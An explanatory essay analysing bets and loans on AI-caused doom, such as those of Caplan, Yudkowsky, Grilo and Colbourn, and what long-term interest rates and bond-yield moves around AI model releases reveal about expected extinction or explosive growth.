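In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that AI is likely to kill everyone. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for US inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended while any biological humans still live on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would still have to pay if AI took permanent control but left some people alive there.

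Vasco Grilo made a much larger loan in 2024 to Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, says he sent €10,000 to PauseAI on Colbourn's behalf. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028.

Colbourn then accepted Caplan's terms as well. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250, and that Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

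Each borrower repays double, so R, the repayment divided by the loan, is 2. The real interest rate on a loan of T years is R^(1/T) − 1.

| Loan | Borrower receives | Borrower repays, before inflation | Length | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan to Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% a year |
| Grilo to Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% a year |
| Caplan to Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | At least 19% a year |

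None of these loans is due yet.

### How likely must doom be for the borrower to gain?

Suppose Colbourn could earn 5% a year after inflation, so that €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 by January 2028. Suppose also that if he were sure the world would survive, he would value €10,000 now and €12,000 then equally. The loan is then worth €12,000 of future money to him, and he must repay €20,000 if the world survives. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that it won't, his expected repayment is 60% of €20,000, or €12,000, and he breaks even. He gains from the loan if he thinks doom is more than 40% likely.

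With r for the yearly return, the general formula is

break-even chance of doom = 1 − (1 + r)^T ÷ R

At 5%, the break-even chance is about 6% for Yudkowsky's loan and about 40% for both of Colbourn's. Doubling the money over 13 years is close to what an ordinary investment might earn, so Yudkowsky needed only a slight fear of doom to come out ahead. The result depends heavily on r:

| Yearly return after inflation | Break-even for Yudkowsky's loan | Break-even for Grilo's loan to Colbourn |
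|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | None needed | 29% |

Someone who could earn 10% a year would gain from Yudkowsky's loan even if they were certain of survival, because they could invest the $100, repay the $200 and keep the rest.

Colbourn's stated estimates of the risk were above his break-even. He told Grilo that human-level AI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom once it arrived. In the comments on Grilo's post, he put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%. But he also hoped that his risky investments would more than double in value if the world survived. If he actually expected that, his r was over 20%, and he could have accepted the loan without fearing doom.

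The formula also assumes that the borrower spends the money before the world ends. Suppose a believer with €20,000 in savings borrows €10,000 on Grilo's terms, spends it, and keeps the savings to repay the debt. If the world ends, they lose their savings and have enjoyed spending €10,000, which they could have done without the loan. If the world survives, they have about €4,000 left after repaying the debt, compared with €12,000 if they had spent their own money instead. A believer with savings is therefore better off spending those first, however likely they think doom is.

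One of Colbourn's critics similarly said that people who bet on doom seem to care about how much money they hold when they should care about how much they spend. Colbourn answered that he wanted to keep about half his money for the long term because he thought there was about a 50% chance of surviving. That is a good reason to keep savings, but not to borrow at 21% when he could spend some of those savings and give up only the 5% they earn. The loan makes financial sense for someone who has no cheaper source of money, or who expects their savings to earn more than the loan costs.

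### Why the lender's side reveals little

Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction was about one in ten million a year. Someone who put the risk at 50% by 2028 could have been just as willing to make the same loan.

Suppose this more worried lender has €10,000 in a share fund. If the world survives, the fund will be worth €12,000 and the loan will pay €20,000. If the world ends, both will be worthless. The loan is better in one case and no worse in the other, so the lender should prefer it at any chance of extinction below 100%. The lender might decide to spend more and save less, but would still rather lend any savings at 21% than invest them at 5%.

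Caplan recognised this in 2017. He described his loan to Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without betting. He would have accepted the same terms for the end of the world from any cause, because he couldn't collect whatever the cause.

Grilo needed to know only how likely Colbourn was to pay if the world survived. He calculated that a 60% chance of full repayment would match his usual 5% return, and he expected to receive about 90%. His 60% and Colbourn's 40% both come from €12,000 ÷ €20,000. Colbourn's 40% includes the chance of extinction, but Grilo can ignore extinction because it would also wipe out his alternative investment.

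### Could the borrower get a cheaper loan?

Extinction cancels a bank loan just as surely as a loan bet. If a bank charges less, a believer should borrow from the bank.

One commenter told Colbourn that he could borrow €10,000 elsewhere, give it to PauseAI, and repay around €15,000 four years later. Paying €20,000 plus inflation was therefore a bad deal for him no matter how likely doom was. The commenter argued that the bet should be compared with four-year personal loans. Another suggested borrowing against investments, which can be cheap for someone who already owns a lot of them.

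Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise and he could lose the collateral. Borrowing against shares would also have exposed him to a forced sale if the market fell sharply.

Grilo suggested that believers borrow from banks until further bank loans cost as much as the bet, then accept the bet too. This makes sense for anyone who wants that much money. It also means that someone who turns down a loan bet may do so because they have cheaper credit, not because they doubt the world will end. To infer their beliefs from the refusal, we would need to know what other loans they could get.

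### What if the borrower dies or doesn't pay?

The break-even chance is the chance that the borrower never repays, for any reason. Suppose a borrower sees a one-in-four chance of failing to repay Grilo's loan even if the world survives, and would suffer no consequences for failing. They would break even at a 20% chance of doom instead of 40%.

Death is one such reason. Someone with a 1% yearly risk of dying has about a 12% chance of dying within 13 years, twice Yudkowsky's break-even chance of doom. If the borrower's death cancelled the debt, that risk alone could justify taking the loan. Yudkowsky and Caplan's agreement therefore passes the debt to Yudkowsky's main heir if that person inherits more than $200 in value from him, and it lets Caplan's heirs collect if Caplan dies. Grilo's agreement also binds Colbourn's heirs.

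A borrower who runs out of money is harder to guard against. In *Betting on bad futures*, a forum discussion of Jones's proposal, a commenter pointed out that someone who expects the world to end will spend everything by then. The lender knows this, so they won't lend. Others replied that the borrower could repay out of future wages, but bankruptcy might cancel the debt first.

Jones suggested *collateral*, property the lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay. He thought a believer might have to promise $2 in twelve years for each dollar borrowed with collateral, and perhaps $4 without it. With r at 5%, the break-even chance of doom is about 10% for the first loan and 55% for the second. Lenders ask for $4 because they don't trust the borrower to pay, and their opinion about doom might be the same in both cases.

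Collateral works best if the borrower can use it while the loan lasts. A believer who had to lock up $200 in cash to borrow $100 would have $100 less to spend before the end. A house is better because its owner can live in it while borrowing against it. But Colbourn had heard, from someone who had consulted a lawyer, that a contract using his house as collateral probably wouldn't be enforceable. An automatic contract backed by cryptocurrency would have required him to lock up cryptocurrency worth far more than the loan, in case its price fell.

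In practice he relied mostly on his reputation. Another participant in the discussion thought this was a poor safeguard, because someone who really expected to die within four years would have little reason to care about their reputation. A believer might even break the agreement for moral reasons, if they thought the money could help save humanity. Colbourn rejected this, saying that the willingness to damage shared institutions for short-term gain was part of what had made AI so dangerous.

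A later arrangement tried to make the promise more enforceable. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, the pseudonymous forum user bruce (2025) reported giving $5,000 to PauseAI US. In return, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people were alive on each date. These payments imply a real interest rate of about 21% a year, similar to Grilo's. The first payment returns much of the money sooner, so bruce would lose less if Colbourn later became unable to pay. They published a template but warned that it was not optimised for enforceability.

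### What else might the borrower want?

Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on Caplan's post that his bet began partly as a joke. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, on a Go match against a computer and on the US presidential election, while Caplan had kept winning. He therefore asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, hoping to exploit Caplan's winning streak. Yudkowsky emphasised that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about when the world would end.

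He could have accepted the bet while being certain that the world would survive, if it was worth more than about $6 to him as a joke or as a way to draw attention to AI risk. At 5% a year, $100 grows to about $188 by 2030, so repaying $200 would leave him $12 worse off, which is equivalent to about $6 in 2017.

Colbourn's €10,000 loan is better evidence because it would cost him about €6,700 in today's money if he didn't fear doom and had no other use for the loan. But he said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the risk and persuade others to do the same. A widely read bet might be worth that much to a campaigner. One critic objected that such bets are misleading when people present them as financial decisions but expect the publicity to make up for their losses.

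Colbourn also borrowed to donate, not to spend on himself. He thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than twice as much in 2028. If he was right, the loan was worthwhile even if the world was certain to survive until 2028. Suppose a donor thinks that doom is impossible before 2028 but likely in the 2030s, and that campaigning works best before governments have chosen their policies. That donor could gladly borrow at 21% because the money would do more good if given early, even though they expect to repay the loan.

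The donation might also change the risk. If €10,000 reduced the chance of human extinction by just one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average in a world of eight billion people. Few donors would turn that down to save €8,000 in 2028, although nobody can measure so small a change in risk. Unlike an ordinary gambler, Colbourn is trying to lose the bet and will happily owe the money if the campaign succeeds.

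Critics replied that Colbourn could have avoided the interest by donating his own savings. Whether that would have been better again depends on what he expected those savings to earn. Grilo may also not have given PauseAI anything otherwise, since he had come to prefer animal welfare charities. In that case, the loan brought PauseAI new money, and Colbourn kept his own funds available for later donations.

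### Why don't believers borrow more?

In his 2026 post, Caplan wrote that he had never met anyone worried about AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years. He thought anyone who took such beliefs seriously would obviously do so.

How strong this argument is depends on how likely and how soon they expect doom to be. Suppose someone has log utility and $2 million in savings and future wages to spend over 40 years. Interest rates are zero, and they would normally spend $50,000 a year. If they think the world may end at a particular date, their best plan is:

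| Chance that the world ends | Yearly spending before that date | Yearly spending afterwards, if they survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, in ten years | $59,000 | $47,000 |
| 50%, in four years | $91,000 | $45,000 |
| 99%, in ten years | $194,000 | $1,900 |

The person who sees a 20% chance of the world ending could manage this by saving a little less for retirement. The person who sees a 50% chance needs an extra $164,000 over four years. If they have few savings, they would have to borrow most of it, and a bank may not lend that much against future wages. If they could borrow only on terms like Colbourn's, which double the debt in about four years, they shouldn't borrow at all. They would have a 50% chance of repaying twice what they borrowed, so each extra dollar spent now would cost them a dollar later on average.

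Caplan's argument is much stronger against people who are nearly certain of extinction. *You can't really bet on doom* describes a computer science professor who put the chance of human extinction within about ten years at 99%. When the psychologist Paul Bloom met him at a festival and asked whether he was saving for retirement, the professor avoided the question. The figures above imply that he should be spending almost everything he has.

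Even so, people's spending isn't a reliable guide to what they believe. *You can't really bet on doom* cites research showing that people who learn they will soon die change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs. This doesn't mean they doubt that they will die. Habit and social pressure may also keep someone who fears AI behaving normally, especially if they want to persuade policymakers, who could take them less seriously if they lived in a visibly reckless way.

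Borrowers could also be right about doom but wrong about the date. Someone who takes out a loan due in 2030 and dies in an AI disaster in 2032 has to repay it and spends their last two years poorer. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) advises people to keep saving and avoid drastic, irreversible decisions, because an ordinary future remains possible. A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* goes further, arguing that someone with a 95% chance of dying tomorrow should still plan for the other 5%, since their savings will matter only if they survive. This would be true if nothing they bought today could make them happier, but someone with years left and an unfulfilled wish to travel could benefit greatly from spending money now.

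Many people who fear doom are trying to prevent it. They may have given up better-paid work or donated their savings, which is a more natural response to the belief than a spending spree. So if people who can borrow cheaply say doom is imminent and nearly certain but don't borrow heavily, that is good evidence against their claims. It is weak evidence about someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20%.

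### What would a market in these loans need?

We can't infer what a market would charge from three private loans, because each borrower and lender settled on terms with little competition. Suppose a trustworthy borrower puts the chance of doom before 2028 at 50%, and both sides can earn 5% elsewhere. On a loan like Grilo's, the borrower would gain at any rate below about 27%, and the lender at any rate above 5%. Both the agreed 21% and a much lower rate, such as 10%, fall within this range.

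Competition would probably push the rate towards the lowest that lenders would accept. Several readers of Grilo's post offered to lend to Colbourn, in amounts from $100 to six figures, but hardly anyone offered to borrow. If these lenders had competed for a single reliable borrower, the rate could have fallen close to 5%, even if the borrower was as worried about doom as before. The rate would rise towards what believers were willing to pay only if they wanted to borrow more than lenders had available.

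To attract strangers, a market in these loans would need standard repayment dates, an agreed definition of doom, and an inflation index with a substitute in case governments stopped publishing it. It would also need collateral that courts would let lenders seize, or an institution that guaranteed payment. Without either, the interest rate would reflect the borrower's risk of default as much as the perceived risk of doom.

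Even with good contracts, the rate would be hard to interpret. Each of these beliefs could lead a borrower to accept Grilo's terms:

| Yearly return the borrower could earn | Chance of doom | Chance of not repaying if the world survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 40% |
| 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 21% | 0% | 0% |

Expected wealth would also affect the rate. A borrower who expects AI to make them rich if the world survives won't find the repayment painful, so they may accept a high rate even if they think extinction is unlikely.

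In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner said he thought the bet was just a loan, apart from the public debate it might start, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He is right in the case of extinction, and a large market in loan bets would mostly reproduce ordinary interest rates for similar borrowers. Nobody could estimate the chance of extinction by comparing the two rates, because extinction would cancel both kinds of debt.

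We could learn more from a loan that is cancelled in a disaster with survivors. Suppose borrowers can get $100 for four years in two ways, with equally good collateral. They can repay $120 whatever happens, or $125 unless the world's population has fallen below a billion, the threshold in Colbourn's agreement with bruce. A lender willing to offer either loan is treating the chance of such a collapse as 1 − 120 ÷ 125, or 4%. That 4% is still a price, so with a k of 4 the real chance would be only about 1%. The comparison also works only if courts could still enforce the ordinary loan after a collapse. If they couldn't, survivors would escape both debts, and borrowers would have no reason to pay the extra $5.

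Lenders could also make repayment depend on the arrival of AI. A commenter on Caplan's post described paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values and the world survives. Interest aside, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks that combination is less than 1% likely. He could think so because he expects such an AI to kill everyone, or because he doubts that anyone will build one while he is alive to pay.

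## What do long-term interest rates say about doom and explosive growth?

Like a private loan bet, a government bond would go unpaid if humanity went extinct. People who lend to a government for 30 years should therefore want a higher interest rate if they think extinction is likely. They should also want a higher rate if they expect an AI-driven boom, because they would already be rich when the government repaid them.

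### The interest-rate equation

Suppose a saver gives up $1 of spending today and gets back 1 + r dollars next year, after inflation. The repayment is worth less to the saver than the same sum today for three reasons. People are impatient, they may not live to spend it, and they may be richer by then. If consumption grows at a rate g, an extra dollar next year is worth (1 + g)^(−γ) times as much as one today. The saver stops lending when the dollar given up and the repayment are worth the same:

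1 = (1 + r) × (1 − extinction risk) × (1 + g)^(−γ) ÷ (1 + impatience)

For small percentages, this is close to

r = impatience + annual extinction risk + γ × growth

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, although they usually count the risk of death as part of impatience. With impatience at 1%, no extinction risk, growth at 2% and γ at 1, the real interest rate is 3%. Changing one number at a time gives:

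| Change | New real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Impatience rises from 1% to 2% | 4% |
| Annual extinction risk rises from zero to 5% | 8% |
| Growth rises from 2% to 30% | 31% |

The last row is an example from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who used the equation in a January 2023 forum post about AI. Expecting extinction and expecting explosive growth both raise the rate, because people have less reason to save if they think they will soon be dead or rich. A rate of 8% could mean that savers fear a 5% annual risk of extinction, or that they expect growth of 7% and no extinction.

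The risk of a disaster that people would survive lowers interest rates. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that consumption will halve, and γ is 2. An extra dollar would be worth four times as much after the disaster, so the average value of a dollar next year rises by 3% and the interest rate falls by about three percentage points. A 1% risk of extinction would instead raise the rate by one point. Interest rates could therefore be low even if people greatly fear AI, as long as they expect to survive the disaster they fear.

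### What Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued

At the end of 2022, the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues thought these rates were far too low for a world on the verge of transformative AI.

To estimate how high rates should be, they took Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, which give transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, then 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They assumed that its arrival would cause extinction 15% of the time and 30% annual growth otherwise. With γ at 1, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. They also tried other forecasts:

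| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The predicted 30-year interest rate is almost the same however dangerous AI is. Using Cotra's dates, it is 5.8% if AI never causes extinction and 6.3% if it always does. The 6.3% follows from the 37% chance, in Cotra's forecasts, that transformative AI won't arrive within 30 years. If its arrival always meant extinction, a 30-year bond would be worth 37% of its normal price, and a buyer at that price would earn about 6.3% a year instead of 2.8%. If its arrival always meant a boom, the bond would still pay, but mostly to people so rich that the money would add little to the bond's value today.

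The model is better at ruling out extreme forecasts than moderate ones. It predicts a real interest rate of 2.8% even without AI, whereas the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's simplicity and rely on the differences between its predictions rather than their levels. But this 1.2-point error is larger than the predicted effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so traders could have believed in that chance without anyone being able to tell from the rate. Belief in a 50% chance by 2027 would have been much harder to miss, since real rates in their data never rose above 5%.

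They preferred interest rates to share prices because extinction and explosive growth would affect shares differently. Extinction would make shares worthless. Explosive growth would raise future profits, but it would also raise the interest rate investors use to convert those profits into a price today, so share prices could rise or fall.

### Where real yields stand now

A bond's *yield* is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures. Halperin told the Mercatus Center on 31 March 2026 that the 30-year real yield was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He considered this well within the historical range and far too low if traders expected 30% growth soon. He also thought an expected rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect, although growth that fast would be astounding.

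If fear of extinction were the only cause, the rise from 1.6% to 2.75% would imply that traders had added 29 percentage points to the chance that their money would be worthless within 30 years. But many other things had changed. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that ordinary 30-year yields, which include expected inflation, in May reached their highest level since 2007. Analysts blamed inflation fears, changing expectations of the Federal Reserve and heavy borrowing by technology companies, which had raised $250 billion worldwide that year.

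That borrowing could raise interest rates even if nobody expected a boom in living standards, so a higher yield may only reflect more corporate spending on AI. A company that borrows to build data centres competes with other borrowers for the same savings. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, point out that this borrowing also adds to the supply of long-term bonds investors have to absorb. According to Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, weaker investment in housing is offsetting the pressure from data centres for now.

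### Does expected growth really raise interest rates?

In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real yields were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. This is weak evidence because yields and growth both change slowly and the periods overlap, so a few long trends can look like many separate observations. A rush of profitable investment could also have raised both yields and growth.

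Later that year, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) ran stricter tests in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They checked whether real yields rose when professional forecasters became more optimistic about long-term growth, and after surges in valuable patents. For countries without inflation-linked bonds, they subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary yields, using surveys covering 89 countries. Higher expected growth raised real rates in these tests too.

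Andrews and Farboodi describe a June 2026 version of the paper, which finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. Earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship, but many used short-term rates, which central banks can raise to slow an economy. This hides any effect of growth on interest rates. Klein, who writes the economics newsletter The Overshoot, notes that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s.

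None of this evidence covers growth anywhere near 30%, and faster growth might not always make money less useful. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings new products as well as more of the old ones, people may have a reason to save for the new ones. Someone who expected to be much richer by 2040 might still want to save more today if they also expected that a treatment that adds 20 healthy years of life would be on sale by then.

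The evidence on extinction is even more indirect. Nobody has a reliable record of how its risk has changed, so Chow and colleagues relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not live to see. But the research showing that dying people change their spending only slightly suggests that the effect on interest rates could be smaller than the equation predicts.

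### Can anyone profit by correcting the rate?

Chow and colleagues reasoned that if interest rates were badly wrong, traders would be missing a chance to make very large profits. Bond prices fall when yields rise, so a trader who expects higher yields can profit by selling bonds short. They estimated that a rise in yields of three percentage points would reduce the value of privately held US government bonds by more than $2 trillion, with about half of the loss on bonds with more than ten years left.

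Critics replied that nobody could enjoy this fortune. If yields rise only when transformative AI arrives, the trader will be either dead or so rich that the profit hardly matters. For the trader to profit earlier, other people must become convinced that AI is coming and start saving less. The trade is therefore a bet on when other people will change their minds, and they may not do so in time.

A well-informed investor could instead spend more today, but no single person spends enough to affect the world's supply of savings. On this view, interest rates reflect the expectations of millions of ordinary savers, and a few people with excellent information about AI can't correct those rates.

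Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, answering that a trader would fail to profit only if AI took over too suddenly for bond traders to react. Suppose a trader expects extinction in 2035 and bets against a 20-year bond, and everyone else comes to agree by 2031. If that raises the bond's yield from 1.6% to 4.6%, its price falls by about 44%, and the trader has four years to spend the profit. But if everyone else agrees only in the last week, the trader gains almost nothing, so the reply is much weaker for a sudden transition than for a gradual one.

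They also pointed out that believers can borrow now, which doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind. Loan bets rest on the same reasoning and have the same limits. Borrowing also wouldn't correct the rate, because few people can borrow enough to move government bond yields.

The critics' argument makes low rates weaker evidence that AI is far away. It also makes rising rates hard to interpret. Anyone who shorted long-term US bonds after reading the post in 2023 would probably have made money by the spring of 2026, because yields rose. But inflation and company borrowing could have raised yields, so the profit wouldn't show that other traders had come to agree about AI.

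### What happens to yields when a new AI model comes out

The level of interest rates depends on too many things for anyone to isolate the effect of AI, so Andrews and Farboodi looked for sudden changes in rates around AI news. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

Yields fell by more than ten *basis points*, or 0.1 percentage points, on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. If traders had simply become more confident of a shared boom, or more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen. The decline usually began two or three weeks before a model's release, perhaps because outside experts had tried some of the models early.

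To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After they adjusted for testing many bonds, random dates produced a result this extreme about 4% of the time when they counted the 15 trading days on either side of each release, and 13% of the time when they counted 30.

They then separated good news from bad using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive. The forecast date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13, and yields fell clearly only around the 17. Randomly chosen dates matched that result less than 1% of the time with the shorter window and 4% with the longer one. The pattern held when they removed any single release, and its direction stayed the same when they removed any three.

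This is reasonably good evidence that bond yields change around these dates, but the sample is small. The longer windows around the 30 releases add up to 1,830 trading days, while the whole period contains only about 800. The average day therefore falls within more than two windows, which leaves very few days outside any window for comparison. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the investment manager PIMCO, looked at 43 release days and also found that long-term yields tended to fall. It covers much the same period, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

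In their simplest model, with γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi find that each release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an abundance so great that money stops mattering. The second number is twice the first because, in the interest-rate equation, a point of growth changes the rate by γ points and a point of extinction risk changes it by one. Both numbers describe the same fall in interest rates. A smaller chance of extreme outcomes can't be the only cause of that fall, because the price of ordinary bonds also changed relative to that of inflation-linked ones.

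Multiplying the estimates by 30 releases gives totals that are hard to believe. Either expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, most of rich countries' normal growth, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. In the second case, traders must have put that chance at 2.93% or more before ChatGPT came out. A risk that high would have added about three points to real yields, but the entire 30-year real yield was about 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and don't insist on this model.

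Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found much smaller effects. They studied the *natural rate*, the real short-term rate that investors expect in five to ten years, once temporary disturbances have passed. Their estimates exclude the extra return investors want for the risk of holding long-term bonds. The natural rate rose by about one percentage point after 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day periods around 26 AI releases.

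News from AI releases therefore doesn't explain why real rates rose, although traders may have learned about AI on other days. The total also averages only about one basis point per release. With γ at 2, that implies a fall in expected growth of about 0.006 percentage points, roughly an eighth of Andrews and Farboodi's estimate. The shorter windows could explain some of the difference. The rest suggests that much of the larger fall in yields came from inflation or the perceived risk of bonds, and less from people's expectations of their future wealth.

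### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

Economists have proposed several reasons why traders might want more bonds after a strong AI release, and they disagree even about whether expected growth has gone up or down:

| Explanation | Expected growth of the economy | Why bonds become more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| AI will disappoint or do harm | Lower | Savers expect to be poorer |
| Extreme outcomes are less likely | Could stay the same | Savers are more likely to need the money |
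| Other people will get the gains | Higher | Bond buyers expect to miss out |
| The rich will save their gains | Higher | More savings compete for safe assets |
| Government finances will improve | Higher | The government's promises look safer |
| The future is more uncertain | Higher or lower | Savers want protection against a bad result |

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may lose income. In an earlier model by Maresca, competition for a share of AI labour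 raised interest rates instead, so the result depends heavily on how people expect to share in the gains.

The interest-rate equation can show the effect if g is the growth in bond buyers' own consumption. If impatience is 1%, γ is 2, and bond buyers expect their consumption to fall by 0.5% a year, the interest rate is 1% − 2 × 0.5% = 0%, however fast the whole economy is growing.

Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that inequality wouldn't matter this much, because people with more wealth have more influence on prices. If a small elite expected to become very rich, they would borrow heavily against their future wealth, and interest rates would still rise. The disagreement is about whether future winners can and do borrow. A founder whose wealth is all in unsold shares may be unable to borrow much of what they expect to have, in which case more cautious savers determine the price of bonds.

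Andrews and Farboodi also describe work by the economist Ricardo Caballero, in which wealthy households save a larger share of their gains and interest rates fall. Falling yields could therefore mean either that bond buyers are getting richer, as in Caballero's work, or that they expect to become poorer, as they might in Maresca's model.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by the economist Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, offers an explanation based on government finances. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises with it, but most government spending doesn't. According to the Congressional Budget Office rules of thumb used in the paper, if growth is 0.1 percentage points slower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

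They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion, or 4%, to the value of US government debt. This would lower ordinary yields by about 70 basis points, though the fine print of the same post gives 101. In an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the 10-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points within three days around 17 releases. Based on the 70 figure, yields would fall by that much if each release raised expected growth by about 0.01 points. But in Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, a similar fall in yields means that expected growth went down.

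Lustig, Kung and Paron acknowledge that Congress could give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s. They expect the government to run deficits for most of the next 30 years, so in their calculation they also assume that it will eventually run large surpluses.

Precautionary saving is the last explanation in the table. Suppose a saver with log utility thinks AI is equally likely to double or halve their income within ten years. On average their income rises by 25%. But an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if their income doubles and twice as much if it halves, so its average value also rises by 25%. They would accept a ten-year interest rate about 2.2 points lower than if their income were certain not to change.

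However, the effect of growth on interest rates can outweigh that of uncertainty. In a 2026 model of an AI boom, summarised in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, interest rates rise moderately even though people save heavily as a precaution.

### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

Andrews and Farboodi found little consistent change in the price of insurance against a US default around the releases, though it should have fallen if US government debt had become safer. Yields on high-quality company bonds also fell after good-news releases. The gap between company and government yields didn't widen, although it should have if only the government had become safer. These results count against the idea that government finances explain everything, but they don't rule it out, because few people trade US default insurance and good AI news could make companies safer at the same time.

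Andrews and Farboodi's calculation also attributes almost none of the fall to uncertainty, but it assumes people's uncertainty about their future spending follows a smooth, fairly regular pattern. A small chance of a disaster that leaves survivors much poorer doesn't fit that pattern well, and that risk is what would make people most eager to own safe bonds. The result is better evidence against a general increase in uncertainty than against fear of such a disaster.

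If faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. None of the explanations in the table obviously accounts for this. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On a separate Metaculus question about human-level AI before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the disappointing releases and 1.3 around the others.

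Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found a larger complication. Most of the models in Andrews and Farboodi's study are *closed*, which means that the company keeps the model's internal numbers, its weights, to itself. Björkegren added *open* models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Over the 15 trading days before and after a release, 30-year yields changed like this:

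| Releases | Change in 30-year yields |
|---|---|
| Closed models | Down 13 to 18 basis points |
| Open models | Up 11 to 15 basis points |
| All 47 together | Close to zero |

The fall around closed releases and the gap between closed and open releases held up well in Björkegren's checks, but the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from chance. None of the other factors checked explained the gap: the models' quality, the open models' country of origin, or the direction of the Metaculus forecast, which mattered a great deal in Andrews and Farboodi's sample.

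Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to see why one kind would make extinction or a boom more likely and the other less. The gap is easier to explain by who benefits. If people expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open models to spread the gains widely, Maresca's mechanism could lower yields after closed releases, while the ordinary effect of growth could raise them after open ones. Open models might also raise yields by leading many more firms to borrow and invest. Improved government finances are a weaker explanation, because wider growth from open models should also bring in more tax. Björkegren does not rule out any of these explanations, or the possibility that the release dates happened to coincide with other news.

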